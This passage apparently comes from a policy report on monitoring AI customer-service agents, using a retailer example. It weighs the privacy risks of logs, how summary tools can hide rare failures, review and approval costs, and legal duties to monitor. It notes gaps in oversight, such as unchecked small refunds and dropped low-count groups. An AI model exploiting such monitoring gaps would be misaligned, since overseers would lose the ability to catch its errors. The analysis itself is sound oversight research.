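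But a log of every conversation is itself a privacy risk. Customers give their addresses and sometimes explain that they missed a return deadline because they were in hospital, and anyone who steals the log gets all of this. Removing names may not be enough. Chan and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activities can help an outsider identify its users. The retailer may also lack permission to share conversations with the vendor, even when the vendor needs them to find a fault.

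Summaries protect customers better but can hide rare failures. The tool behind Anthropic's study groups similar actions and leaves out any group with too few actions or customers. This omission matters little in a study of typical use, but it is serious for a monitor because a dangerous failure may at first affect only one or two customers. The researchers also could not read the underlying records to check how Claude had classified them.

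Some checks need no personal data in the log. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which the agent handles placeholders and a trusted program fills in the real values at the end. That program could also run the retailer's check for refunds to the wrong account and record only whether the two accounts match. Personal data is harder to keep out of logs of free text, since a customer can mention an illness in any sentence.

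The retailer could also store full conversations for six months, with access limited to a few auditors, and keep daily counts of flags for several years. The counts would be enough to reveal a slow drift between last January and this December, but because they contain no names, they would not show which customers were affected.

### What monitoring costs

The records take little space to store but many hours to read. If a conversation takes up 50 kilobytes, a year of 182,500 conversations fits into about nine gigabytes, less than the storage of an ordinary phone. At six minutes each, reviewing 20 conversations a day takes two hours, and reviewing all 500 would take 50 hours, the work of nearly seven full-time employees.

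Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned the cost of long agent tasks in particular, and said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the expense. Vendors have little reason to build in monitoring unless customers will pay for it. Baker and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, expect that developers may also have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep agents easy to monitor.

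One argument for legal duties is that operators will probably monitor too little without them, because operators pay for monitoring while their customers suffer many of the failures. The counterargument is that badly designed duties take up limited staff time that monitoring also needs. One workshop participant complained that compliance procedures could delay field studies by months, including studies of how people use these systems.

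Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because it says they create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in this position, since agents are easier to sell when they need less supervision, and its data do not show that experienced users catch more mistakes by watching than by approving. But the retailer example supports part of its argument. If each conversation involves five actions, employees would have to approve 2,500 actions a day. At ten seconds each, that would take almost seven hours and leave little time to notice a wrong account number. If only refunds over 100 dollars needed approval, and there were ten a day, an employee could spend five minutes on each and finish in under an hour. The smaller refunds would then go out unchecked, and the retailer would have to rely on audits to find out how many were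 wrong.
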